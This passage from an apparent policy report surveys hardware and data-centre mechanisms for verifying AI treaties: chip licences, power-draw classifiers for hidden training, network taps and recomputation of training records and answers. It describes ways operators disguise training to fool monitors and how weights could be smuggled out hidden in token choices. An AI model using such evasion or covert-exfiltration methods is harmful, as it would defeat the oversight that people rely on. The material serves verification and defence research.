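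The Chip Security Act falls well short of Foster's proposal to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Senate version required location checks but only a study of other security features, which the government could later make compulsory "if appropriate", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 also left further safeguards to a study, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports.

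The circuits for licensing could be small. *Hardware-Level Governance* describes a design by James Petrie that spreads thousands of security blocks across a chip, each able to stop part of it. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Under a RAND scheme, an unlicensed chip would instead slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed, so a site with 100,000 unlicensed chips would have the computing power of 1,000 licensed ones.

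A verifier cannot learn from a licence what a chip has computed. The authority could refuse to renew the licence until an auditor had seen satisfactory logs, but another mechanism would have to produce those logs. FlexHEG would provide both the evidence and the control, but it would require a much more complicated device. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, recommend pursuing licences alongside FlexHEG, to reduce risks sooner and to prepare for FlexHEG. Licensing makes sense for smuggling, where the aim is to make stolen chips useless, but it helps less with an agreement between states, which would need to know what licensed chips were doing.

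### How ready these features are

*Hardware-Level Governance* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table shows those that depend on features in or around the chip.

| Readiness | Features |
|---|---|
| Available now | None |
| Near term (engineering work but no basic research) | Attestation based on commercial trusted execution environments; location checks by software |
| Needs research | Attestation that can withstand a state; proof of what a whole training run did; tamper-resistant counters of operations; FlexHEG; off-switches and licences enforced by hardware |
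| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed; limits built into chips on their links to other chips |

The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along. The first row is empty even though companies already sell chips with attestation, because a regulator would still need software and procedures that nobody has finished. Cloud customers can use those features as they are. The features that a treaty between rivals would need most are all in the last two rows.

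### Trusting another country's chips

China and the United States could not rely on signatures from each other's chips, because Nvidia or Huawei could have kept a copy of the keys or built in a hidden way to produce false reports.

Petrie and Aarne propose trusting the guarantee processor, which can be much simpler than the AI chip. Its designers could publish the whole design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Both sides could then pick finished processors at random, take them apart and compare them with the design. If a manufacturer had altered every processor, even a few samples would contain the alteration, although the examiners would still have to recognise it. Both sides could also install three processors from different manufacturers and accept any result that at least two of them produce, so that no single manufacturer could falsify a result.

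These methods are plausible, but they require the manufacturer to open its production to foreign experts. They are also easier to apply to a new, simple processor than to the AI chips already in use.

### Chips without the features

Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide would cost about $600 billion. No government is likely to pay this for verification alone, so the security features would have to spread as operators bought new chips.

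Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers started work. They allow one to four years to add the features to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to become useless for frontier development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance* suggests that control over advanced chip production could become too dispersed for anyone to impose such features by about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one. The older chips would still be useful for training less advanced models.

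Retrofitting existing hardware would be faster than designing new chips. The manufacturer might add licensing to existing chips through a firmware update, and operators could fit new network cards or put seals and cameras on their servers. These measures would be easier to defeat than features designed into the chip, so they would suit domestic regulation better than a treaty between rival countries.

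### When the owner attacks the chip

Someone with a chip in a laboratory can try to read its key, disturb its power supply while it checks a signature, or alter its circuits. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat even today's best enclosures, though nobody knows what doing so would cost per chip.

The cost of opening a chip's enclosure matters because a large violation needs many chips. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months. If opening each enclosure without damaging the chip cost $20,000, the attack would cost $600 million. That is less than the chips would cost at $30,000 each, so a determined state might pay. But it would also have to hide 30,000 opened enclosures from inspectors who examine a random sample. *Hardware-Level Governance* therefore argues that hardware for a treaty doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking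 it leaves evidence. A flaw that let an operator defeat every chip's protections through software would be far more dangerous, because exploiting it would cost almost nothing per chip and might leave no physical trace.

### Who could switch the chips off

A licensing authority could use its power for purposes unrelated to AI safety. In a trade dispute, it could refuse to renew licences and shut down the data centres that another country's banks, hospitals and factories depend on. *Hardware-Level Governance* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no comparable power to switch off nuclear plants remotely. Countries that import chips would have good reason to reject a system that gave the United States this power.

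Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several governments. How well this works depends on how many signatures a licence needs. The numbers below assume that five governments take part.

| Signatures needed | Governments that must agree to permit a forbidden run | Governments that must refuse to shut a chip down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If a chip's license needs only one of the five governments' signatures, any government can license its own violations, but if it needs all five, any government can shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring three signatures is a reasonable compromise, provided that no three of the five governments are close allies. An agreement between only the United States and China would have no middle option, because requiring one signature would let each country license its own violations, and requiring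 both would let each shut down the other's chips, though it could expect retaliation.

A chip could also keep some functions after its licence expires. Petrie and colleagues propose basic rights that would never expire, such as using chips in small clusters or running models already approved as safe. Hospitals could then keep using their existing AI systems during a dispute. But owners would have little reason to install an update that narrowed those rights, so any loophole in them might be permanent.

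Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which the operator would approve its own licences, using a small number of known chips, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. The verifier would see every licence but could not withhold one. FlexHEG devices set up only for verification would likewise give other states no new means of coercion.

States would then have to deter violations by threatening a response. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement remains stable if a cheater caught early has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance of power. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero and keeping the agreement counts as 1, cheating at these limits has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.75 ×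 1.5, which is also about 1. A government that valued victory much more highly would need a stronger deterrent. Built-in enforcement could provide one for a while, but a state with its own chip factories could eventually make chips without it.

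## Power sensors and network taps in data centres

A verifier that relies on security features inside a chip has to trust whoever made the chip, and most chips now in use lack those features. The verifier could instead bring its own equipment, such as sensors that measure the electric current a chip draws and network taps that record the data passing between chips or into and out of a cluster.

Baker and colleagues see two main advantages in such devices. Operators can add them to existing clusters without replacing any chips, and the devices can come from a separate supply chain whose designers put security first. Chip designers often have to give up some speed to gain security.

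The operator also has reason to distrust a device in its data centre, which could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose using a simple, published design and taking apart a random sample of devices, much as for FlexHEG's guarantee processor. The operator could also scan every device and keep them all off the internet, and the verifier could seal each one in a tamper-evident case. These precautions are much easier with a current meter than with a chip that has 80 billion transistors.

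With power sensors and network taps, the verifier has to infer what a chip is doing from the outside, which leaves a margin of error. Baker and colleagues therefore think these devices suit the early years of an agreement, when a small share of undeclared computing would not yet be enough for a serious violation.

### Why training and inference draw current differently

A chip draws more current when more of its circuits are switching, so the current is a side channel, a physical trace from which an observer can infer what the chip is doing. To answer a prompt, the chip makes a forward pass, in which data move through the model's layers. Reading the prompt keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, while writing the answer token by token depends more on how fast the chip can fetch weights from memory.

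Training adds two phases to each forward pass. A backward pass calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An optimiser update then changes the weights. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that training is easiest to recognise by this update. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the current drops sharply for a moment.

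Power use in a training cluster also rises and falls about once a second. The chips compute together, then exchange results and wait for the slowest among them, and power falls by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange. Inference servers handle different requests at different times, so their power use usually does not rise and fall together.

Total energy is a weaker clue. Training on a token takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it, but a site serving customers would use about as much energy as a training site if it processed three times as many tokens.

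### Classifiers and signature checks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes two ways to interpret such signals. In the usual one, the verifier records examples of training and of permitted work, including any disguises it can think of, and fits a classifier to tell them apart. It then applies the classifier to the operator's chips. The classifier may fail if those chips behave differently from the verifier's own, or if the operator invents a new disguise.

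In a signature check, the verifier records the signal that declared work produces on the operator's own chips and later flags any signal that departs from the recording. The verifier needs no examples of training to set this up. The check is also harder to deceive than one that looks for signs of training, because it is more difficult to make hidden work look like the declared work than to make it not look like training. However, the operator has to declare everything it runs, including harmless jobs, or the check will raise constant alarms.

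### Tests on real chips

Gargiulo and Kulp built a classifier that uses power draw to tell whether a single Nvidia H200 chip is doing training, inference or other work. They clamped a current probe around the chip's power cable and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The classifier was 97 per cent accurate on models it had not been trained on. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, so a much slower and cheaper sensor would have done nearly as well.

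They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They fitted the classifier to three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each disguise. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only between 48 and 88 per cent under the other. Adding a rule that detects the optimiser update raised this to at least 98 per cent, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may not work on others. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

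In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested more kinds of hardware. They made about 1,400 recordings on nine types of Nvidia chip, and their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When they fitted it to eight of the chip types, it also worked on the ninth. In five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and then refitted the classifier to catch them. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent against the hardest disguises, which were designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.

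This study used counters built into the chips, which report power, temperature and memory use once a second. The operator's software reads those counters and could falsify the readings, so the method would need tamper-resistant readings, which today's chips don't provide. The results are still useful for external sensors because they suggest that training and inference differ in similar ways across many chips.

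*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) seems to report the first test of a signature check with an external sensor. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. The check raised an alarm when at least three of five successive readings looked unlike this work.

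On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in the declared inference. The check detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm was already active when 47 of the episodes began, so the check did not have to raise a new one for those. The test also left out the disguise that had caused the most trouble in the other two studies.

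Kimpson ran the same recordings through two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One misclassified all of the declared prompt reading as training. The other rarely did so but completely missed one of the hidden runs. A classifier that does well in the laboratory where it was developed may therefore do badly on another operator's ordinary work, even on the same type of chip.

### When the reference recording is wrong

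The weak point of a signature check is its reference recording of declared work. If the recording leaves something out, the verifier will soon notice. When idle time was missing from the recording, Kimpson's check signalled an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

A contaminated recording, made while the operator is training a model, is worse because the check can later accept hidden training as normal, with no unusual alarms to reveal the fault. A small amount of training in the wrong part of the recording was enough to hide one of Kimpson's runs.

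The verifier would therefore have to witness the recording and make sure no training takes place during it. It would also need to record on several days, because a check based on a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Afterwards, it could test the check by running known training. This would have exposed one of Kimpson's faulty checks, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. Another faulty check still flagged ordinary training but missed a hidden run, so the test work has to resemble what an operator might hide.

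### False alarms on 100,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable on a single chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. If each took someone ten minutes to investigate, the site would need about 1,900 investigators on duty at all times.

This figure is very rough because it is based on a single alarm, which came while the chip was idle. Kimpson's test day included less than half an hour of declared inference. No alarms occurred in that time, but this is compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or 630,000 an hour across the site.

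Classifiers have the same problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the recordings that contained no training. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are secretly being used for training. The classifier would correctly flag about 990 of them, but it would also flag about 3,000 of the other chips, so three out of four flagged chips would not be training.

The verifier can reduce false alarms by pooling readings from many chips. If each of the 11,000 hourly alarms lasted ten seconds, about 32 chips would be in false alarm at any moment. If these alarms were independent, the count would almost never reach 100, whereas a hidden run on 1,000 chips could easily push it above 100. But false alarms may not be independent, since a software update could change the current of every chip in the building at once. Missed detections can also coincide, because a disguise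 that works on one chip will probably work on the others running the same job.

Follow-up checks can resolve many of the remaining alarms before the verifier sends an inspector. Software could first compare each alarm with the operator's log, and the verifier could then have some of the recorded work re-run. If automatic checks explained 999 of every 1,000 alarms, 11 an hour would be left. The verifier could investigate a random tenth of these and still catch a long violation. If a hidden run caused 100 unexplained alarms, the chance of investigating none of them would be about 1 in 40,000.

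Even a correct alarm from a signature check shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's check reacted to undeclared non-AI work as strongly as to training. Inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation, just as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly.

### One meter for a whole site

A meter on the site's main power supply would avoid the need for 100,000 sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that looks for the once-a-second rhythm of a training run in a site's power use. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the software applies a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to track a signal whose frequency changes.

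The software was tested only on simulated power data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96 per cent of training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An electricity company's billing meter typically reports every 15 or 30 minutes, which is far too slow.

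At a rate of 1 per cent, an honest site would still cause about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive recordings. For each one, the software calculates p, the share of honest recordings that look at least as much like training. It converts this into a score

e = 1/(2√p)

and multiplies the scores together. A recording with p = 0.5 scores 0.71 and makes the product smaller, while one with p = 0.01 scores 5. For an honest operator the scores average 1, so the product has no tendency to grow. The alarm goes off when it exceeds 1,000, which takes five recordings in a row with p = 0.01. If the recordings are independent, this will happen to at most one honest operator in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, there were three false alarms.

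The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. The combined test still caught 44 per cent of runs disguised this way within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. In a small training experiment, the disguise also required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. If the overhead were similar at full scale, an operator disguising a run of 10^26 operations would need nearly twice as much computation.

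| Position of the sensor | Sensors for 100,000 chips | False alarms | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip | 100,000 | About 11,000 an hour before pooling | Recordings from single chips |
| Each rack of 72 chips | About 1,400 | Unknown | None in these studies |
| The site's power supply | One or a few | One or two in 1,000 days | Simulation |

A single meter has other limits. Some legitimate work also has a regular rhythm, such as running a model on large batches of test questions. Equipment that smooths a site's power demand for the grid's benefit could remove the rhythm from the readings, unless the verifier placed the meter between that equipment and the chips.

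The meter also cannot show whether a run was too large. At a site allowed to train models below 10^26 operations, permitted runs would set off the alarm. Measuring total energy would not solve this, because *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power measurements alone limit hidden computation only weakly. It also found that re-running declared work tightens the limit considerably.

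### From a test model to a frontier cluster

Kimpson's model had 168 million weights; a trillion-weight model has about 6,000 times as many. It ran on one chip, with a short list of declared tasks. A commercial data centre may serve dozens of models to millions of customers, with new versions every few weeks, and the verifier would have to add each new kind of work to the reference. Nobody has yet measured how quickly this effort would grow.

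Rahman and Tajdari came closer to realistic conditions, with models of up to 70 billion weights and servers with up to eight chips. They detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread across several chips, a higher rate than on single chips, because communication between the chips gave the classifier more information.

Another reason larger clusters could be easier to monitor is that their chips' power draw rises and falls together. On a single older Nvidia chip, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4 per cent, because the chip had no others to wait for. In a cluster, the signal grows in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out and grow only with the square root of that number. Going from one chip to 10,000 would make the rhythm stand out 100 times more clearly against such fluctuations. This is a reasonable prediction,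 but testing it would require measurements at a working data centre, and operators treat those as proprietary.

### Fingerprinting traffic with a network tap

Power readings do not show what happened to the results of hidden work. An operator who wants to use those results elsewhere has to get them out of the building. The hashing device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues is meant to cover all data that enters or leaves by cable.

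The device would sit inside the site, at a point where the operator has already removed the encryption used on the internet. To block hidden messages, it would overwrite the parts of each data packet that a sender can fill in freely and release packets on a fixed schedule. It would then compute one hash for each group of packets. The operator would have to store all the original data so that, when the verifier challenges a hash, the secure facility can repeat the computation from the stored prompts and check that it produces the same hash.

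The size of the groups matters because hashing every packet separately would require the verifier to store an enormous number of hashes, while making one hash a month would mean repeating a month of work for a single challenge.

Very small groups would also endanger privacy. The verifier cannot reverse a hash but can guess what went into it. If each packet held one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could compute every possible hash in advance and read every answer by looking up its packets' hashes. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing packets in larger groups, which makes guessing impractical.

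### Avoiding a processor that both sides must trust

An ordinary version of this device would need a processor that both sides trusted, but neither side could easily rule out a hidden flaw in the other's hardware. Cankaya and colleagues instead let each side install its own processors and check the other's work through optical splitters, simple glass components that divide the light in a fibre between two outputs. A splitter contains no software, and it lets each side read what the other's equipment sends without being able to change it.

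The verifier's processor computes the hashes. The operator receives a copy through a splitter, computes the same hashes from its own data and compares the two sets. Any difference could mean that the verifier's processor is sending out secrets. The hashes then pass through a timing device controlled by the operator, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that this device has not altered them.

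The device also needs random numbers to overwrite the free parts of each packet. If one side chose these numbers, it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. In the simplest case, each side picks 0 or 1, and the result is 1 if the numbers differ and 0 if they match. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot control the outcome.

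### Cost and remaining gaps

Nobody has built the complete device, so its cost is an estimate. For a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. They assume that every token travels in its own packet with 200 bytes of additional data, so more efficient packaging could reduce the storage many times over. The estimate excludes the costs of guarding the building and running the secure facility, which could be much higher than the cost of the drives.

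The tap would not prevent hidden computation or show that declared work was allowed. It would also work only if data could not leave the building another way. An operator could try to carry out a storage drive or send data by radio, so guards and inspectors would have to control the whole site.

The most serious known gap is that an operator could hide information in the model's answers. When a facility repeats a computation, rounding differences can change some of the tokens, so the verifier has to accept small deviations, which the operator could use to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token, which comes to 40 million bits a second on a fully used site with 200,000 chips. That is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes every calculation exactly repeatable could close most of this gap, and DeepSeek has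 already published such software.

Some results are so small that even a nearly perfect tap might not stop them from leaving the data centre. For example, a hidden model might search a piece of software for a week and find a flaw that can be described in only a few thousand characters.

### Taps inside the cluster

Taps between chips could provide evidence about what the chips are computing. In training, information about errors flows backwards from a model's later layers to its earlier ones. Scher and Thiergart describe an arrangement in which some chips hold the early layers, others hold the later ones, and the network lets data pass only from the first group to the second. Inference would still work if an exception allowed each finished token to return to the first group, but ordinary training across those chips would not. This would probably need specially designed network equipment,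 and it is unclear how easily an operator could get around it.

Recording all traffic between chips would be harder still. Baker and colleagues note that the fastest links use proprietary hardware, sometimes in the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign that hardware. Taps between servers or racks would be easier to install but would miss the traffic within each server. If the operator encrypts its internal traffic, the verifier's equipment would need the keys, and anyone who stole them could read the traffic.

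## Checking declared training and deployment by recomputation and proof

A verifier can confirm a declared workload by repeating part of it and comparing the results, or by asking the operator for a mathematical proof that the computation took place as described. Sensors and network taps can reveal that something at a data centre doesn't fit the operator's records, but they can't confirm that the records are true.

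### Weight snapshots and training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out how a verifier could use random snapshots of chip memory to check training. The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware takes a snapshot of the model weights in memory. The operator keeps the snapshot but cannot change the stored hash.
2. The operator keeps a training record. It contains the settings, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights from regular points in the run.
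3. The verifier picks some of the operator's chips at random, inspects them for tampering and reads their hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator submits the training record that led to those weights.
5. The verifier re-runs random segments of the record to see whether each checkpoint leads to the next. If the record holds up, the verifier compares it with the rule, for instance by adding up the computation.

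The operator would at first hand over only hashes of the record. Declared computations would be re-run on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the verifier would never see the weights or the data.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only part of it. But even that part has millions or billions of weights, and two different training runs would practically never produce the same values. Snapshot times have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

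A bigger run leaves snapshots on more chips, so a verifier can detect it by inspecting fewer chips. The table shows how many chips a verifier would have to inspect each year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end. Shavit assumed that each chip takes a snapshot about every ten days and that the operator uses at least double the permitted compute, since a snapshot taken before the run passes the limit does not prove a violation.

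| Compute limit (FLOP) | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimated that the work would take about 232 inspectors for a limit of 10^25 FLOP and 10 million faster chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 inspectors in 2021. Epoch AI now counts 20.2 million frontier chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

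The scheme covers only chips that can take secure snapshots, which excludes most of those now in use. Firmware also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit accepts that until someone solves that problem, governments would have to exempt some chips, and the verifier could vouch only for the rest.

### Re-running random segments

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats a sample. Suppose an operator's record divides training on 10^13 tokens into 100,000 segments, and 1 per cent of them are false. The chance that 300 random checks miss every false segment is

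0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. These checks repeat only 0.3 per cent of the run. If the run took 6 × 10^24 operations, 1,000 trusted chips sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second could do the checking in about 12 and a half hours. The operator has to submit hashes of the whole record before the verifier picks the segments, or it could repair the chosen ones.

If only ten segments were false, the verifier would have to re-run about 26 per cent of the training for the same chance of finding one. Those ten segments would contain a billion tokens, enough to teach a model a good deal about a forbidden subject. Re-running samples is therefore a much better check on total compute than on the contents of the training data.

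Recomputing even one segment of a frontier training run takes enough trusted chips to hold the whole model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing the work into blocks by layer as well as by time. The operator records the data that pass between groups of layers, and the weights at the start and end of every few steps. A block might cover four layers over three steps, which is small enough for a trusted execution environment (TEE) on an ordinary server processor to recompute. The records of neighbouring blocks must match where the blocks meet, so checks on separate blocks together form a check on the run.

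Jin and colleagues designed this for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt a model. They assume that the company cannot break into the TEE, which rival states could not assume about each other.

### Why honest results differ

Even a verifier who repeats a segment faithfully will usually get slightly different weights. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a chip kept three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,000, and so would adding another 4. Adding the two 4s together first would give a total of 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many jobs the chip is handling at once.

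Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, although the software was set to pick the most likely token every time. In training, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the differences build up. The verifier therefore starts each segment from a recorded checkpoint and accepts the result if it is close enough to the next one:

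‖W′ − W‖ < ε

Here W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's result, and ε is the greatest distance between them that rounding could explain. If ε is too small, the verifier will accuse honest operators, and if it is too large, dishonest operators can make changes undetected. Software that fixes the order of operations can remove the rounding differences, but only if the verifier uses the same kind of chip and the same programs as the operator.

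### Forged training records

Re-running segments of training between checkpoints began as a way to settle disputes over who owned a model. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a developer shows that it trained a model by producing the data and checkpoints that led to it. Such a record would be hard for a thief with only the finished weights to fake, but Shavit reports that other researchers later forged records that passed the original checks.

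Forged training records are a bigger threat to a treaty than to a dispute over a stolen model. An operator that broke the rules has the true record and can base a forgery on it. It may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training, which would make no sense for a thief. Shavit defined a stricter goal for this case, under which the verifier accepts only the original record or one very close to it, but left open how to achieve it.

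Some precautions would make forgery harder. An operator might present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, a treaty could require every run to start from random weights that a public program generates from a short number, so that the verifier can regenerate them. The treaty could also require the operator to submit hashes of its data and settings before training. The operator could then no longer fit a false record to a snapshot, because nobody knows in advance what the snapshot will contain. Submitting hashes of the data in advance is difficult with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the training data doesn't exist when the run begins.

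The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does. But in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting forged code and data as an open problem. For now, a successful re-run is good evidence that a company's records are accurate, but weaker evidence that a state's records are accurate if the state has spare chips it could use to forge them.

### Compute accounting

A true record of one training run doesn't rule out a second run on the same chips. To look for one, the verifier compares the operations that the declared work needed with the operations that the site performed. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training a model with N weights on D tokens takes

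C ≈ 6ND

operations. Suppose the operator declares one model with 10^11 weights and 10^13 tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^24 operations. The site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and the sensors suggest that they ran at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds. In that time they performed

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

operations. The declared run accounts for 58 per cent of this total. The other 42 per cent, about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, would be enough to train a second model with 73 billion weights on the same data.

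The gap doesn't prove a violation. To save memory, operators often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can raise the computation needed for training from six operations per weight per token to eight. The declared run would then account for 77 per cent of the total. Experiments and failed runs could explain the rest, but the operator would have to declare those too, with records that the verifier could sample.

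Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, so N should count only those weights. If the declared model used a tenth of its weights for each token, its training would have taken only 6 × 10^23 operations, leaving 94 per cent of the site's work unexplained.

The result also depends heavily on the estimated speed. If the chips had run at 23 per cent of full speed instead of 40, the declared run would account for everything. An operator with something to hide could therefore claim that its software was inefficient. The verifier could time a re-run on the same kind of chips, but the operator might have declared slow software on purpose. Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best speed a given workload could reach on a given cluster is an open problem. With a good estimate, the verifier could at least question an operator whose software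 was unusually slow.

### Recomputing sampled answers

After deployment, the claim to check is usually that a particular model, such as one that passed agreed safety tests, produced the answers users received. Companies that serve models have a financial incentive to run a compressed version. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison of companies serving Moonshot's Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version on a rough measure of how the model used software tools.

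To check an answer, the verifier needs the prompt, the answer, the seed used to generate it, and a copy of the declared model on trusted chips. The model gives each possible next token a score. The software then adds a random amount to every score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed is a number that determines these random amounts, so the verifier can calculate which token the software should have picked. The verifier can process the finished answer all at once, which makes checking it three to five times as fast as generating it.

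Karvonen and colleagues measure how far each token in the answer departs from the one the verifier expected:

δ = [s(e) + T·g(e)] − [s(a) + T·g(a)]

The expected token is e, and the token in the answer is a. For each, s is the model's score and g is the random amount. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. If the tokens match, δ is zero. If δ is 0.01, rounding may have swapped two tokens with nearly equal totals, whereas a value of 3 suggests a different model or different settings. The verifier caps extreme values of δ, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with the average for honest answers.

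The researchers tested the method on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups per model. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish the declared model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the software stored intermediate data less precisely. When honest providers used different types of chip, the basic method could not reliably detect a small change in sampling temperature in the largest model.

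Because the verifier needs the weights, outsiders can use this method only on open-weight models. A closed model would have to be re-run in a secure facility, as in the design by Cankaya and colleagues. Customers who don't know the seed can ask for answers at a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness. But a dishonest provider could run the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for all other requests. Karvonen and colleagues did not test the method with a common way of speeding up answers, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check.

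Recomputation can confirm only answers that reach the verifier. If the operator also runs an undeclared model, the verifier needs a network tap or some other complete record of traffic to find out that that model's answers exist.

### Data hidden in the answers

Even if all traffic is recorded, an operator could hide data in the choice of tokens, at a rate of about 0.1 bits per token according to Cankaya and colleagues. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how far recomputation can reduce this rate. In their scenario, an intruder takes over a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights in ordinary answers. Their method recomputes each token with the known seed and flags those that rounding is unlikely to explain.

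The tests covered four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, the method cut the data that an intruder could send without detection to less than 0.5 per cent of what was otherwise possible. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives it as less than 1 per cent and the introduction as 0.01 per cent. In answers of a thousand tokens, a rate of 1 per cent would mean about ten false flags per answer, while 0.01 per cent would mean about one false flag for every ten answers.

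At either rate, a busy server would set off alarms constantly. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, instead accumulate weak evidence over many answers, as the test for a site's power meter does. They first measure how often honest answers contain mismatches of various sizes. In their four models, 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so the size of a mismatch is more informative than its presence.

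Each new answer then raises or lowers a running score. An honest server has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever setting off the alarm, but only while the prompts and software resemble those used for the initial measurements.

For each model, the researchers simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers by resampling their recordings. When the attacker did not know the seed, the test detected every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data only where two tokens were nearly tied, so that the mismatches looked like rounding errors. When this attacker hid 0.026 bits per token, the test still caught every stream from Qwen3-32B, but it caught none from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with more rounding noise, even at 0.030 bits per token.

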